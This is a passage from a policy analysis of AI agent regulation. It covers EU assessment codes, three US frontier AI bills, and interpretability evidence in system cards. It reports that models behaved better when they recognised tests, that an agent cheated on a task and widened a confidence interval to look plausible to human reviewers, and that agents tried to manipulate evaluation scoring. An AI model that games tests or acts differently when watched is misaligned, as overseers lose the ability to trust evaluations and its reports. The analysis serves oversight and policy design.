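The EU has also begun to prepare assessors for agents. In the July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council created the code AIH 0401 for assessment bodies, which covers systems based on emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". The code defines what a body may assess but sets no requirements for the agent. Its boundary is also unclear, since most agents are built on general-purpose models, which have their own code, AIH 0301, so an assessor might need both. Many agents, including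 general coding agents, will never be assessed under these codes, because they cover only AI in certain regulated products and certain biometric systems.

In the United States, three proposals would create a regulator for frontier AI in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Main control |
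|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards that apply before internal or public use |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to type approval for vehicles. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. Their comparison covers tests, standards and approvals but mentions no requirement that anyone be able to interpret a model.

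The SAFE AI Act comes closest to such a requirement because it would let the government demand "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. A regulator could reasonably conclude that people cannot oversee work they do not understand. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to find the causes. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

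None of the three is law. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI supports mandatory national rules and a California bill on standards for AI auditors. Without agreed measurements of the kind Cotra finds missing, these auditors may mostly check whether a company has followed its own procedures, which is weak evidence of how the system behaves, as it is in audits of robot makers.

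### Interpretability findings in system cards

Developers already publish some evidence from inside models in system cards, which report a model's test results and safety findings. An early example is Anthropic's September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to recognising that a scenario was artificial. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

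This finding suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on detecting that it was being tested, which an assessor could not have discovered from any number of ordinary test runs. The experiment was an intervention in Pearl's sense, but suppressing a pattern can disturb other parts of the computation, and the researchers could suppress only the patterns they had found. An experiment with no effect would therefore not prove that the model treats tests and real use alike.

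Anthropic used the result to judge how far to trust its behavioural tests. It did not set a pass mark for interpretability, and one seems hard to define. An aircraft maker can state how often a runway detector may fail, but nobody has established how much of a model's internal activity researchers must understand before the model is safe to release.

URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-generated summary of a METR report, mentions a later case from an Anthropic system card. An agent had cheated on a task and widened a confidence interval to make its solution "look plausible", while its reasoning referred to human review. The summary also mentions interpretability, but the written reasoning already revealed what the agent was doing. Interpretability would add most when a model does the same thing without writing it down.

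A model's training history can also help explain what caused its behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to check whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. For the July incident, engineers could retrain a model without the impossible tasks and see whether it still tried to manipulate the scoring. This would be more like an accident investigation than an inspection of the model's weights. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and by then the developer may have released another model.

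### Extending robot certification, or replacing it

Supporters of extending robot certification to agents can point out that authorities approve a machine for a particular use and could do the same for agents. A certificate might cover an agent that edits one company's code, has no internet access, and cannot release anything until automatic tests pass and an engineer approves the change. Its permissions would then limit its operating domain, and the company could count its changes. Engineers could also restore the previous version if a change goes wrong, which is a better safe state than a humanoid has. Authorities could widen the certificate as evidence accumulates, much as EASA intends to start with less critical functions.

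The general principles of risk management also apply to AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Waymo's injury record is good even on open streets, where the company cannot list every situation its cars might encounter. If regulators waited until researchers could interpret a frontier model, they would have no rules for the agents already in use.

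The first argument against this is that those restrictions exclude much of the work people buy a general agent to do. They want it to take on tasks that nobody specified in advance, and a certificate for one repository covers few of those. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that existing risk management standards were developed for narrow AI, and that safety practices for frontier AI can conflict with or undermine established frameworks. Robot certification also assumes that the machine does not work against its own safeguards. Unlike Waymo's cars, which have no influence over how researchers count crashes, the agents in the July evaluation tried to affect how the test scored them.

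Restrictions work well for agents with narrow access if engineers can analyse what enforces them. The argument for evidence from inside the model is stronger for an agent with wide access to software and networks. Two agents can have identical test records even if one is safe and the other behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the second agent recognises every test, only evidence from its internal workings, training or actual use can distinguish it from the safe one, and evidence from use may come after the harm.

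An authority could ask for evidence from inside the model in a form it can check. For example, a developer that claims its agent treats tests and real work alike could predict that suppressing the internal patterns linked to recognising tests will not change the agent's behaviour. Outside evaluators would choose the tasks and run the experiment. If the agent misbehaved more often, the developer would have to withdraw the claim or show that the suppression had caused the misbehaviour by damaging the model. If the agent's behaviour did not change, the claim would hold only for the patterns that researchers know how to find.
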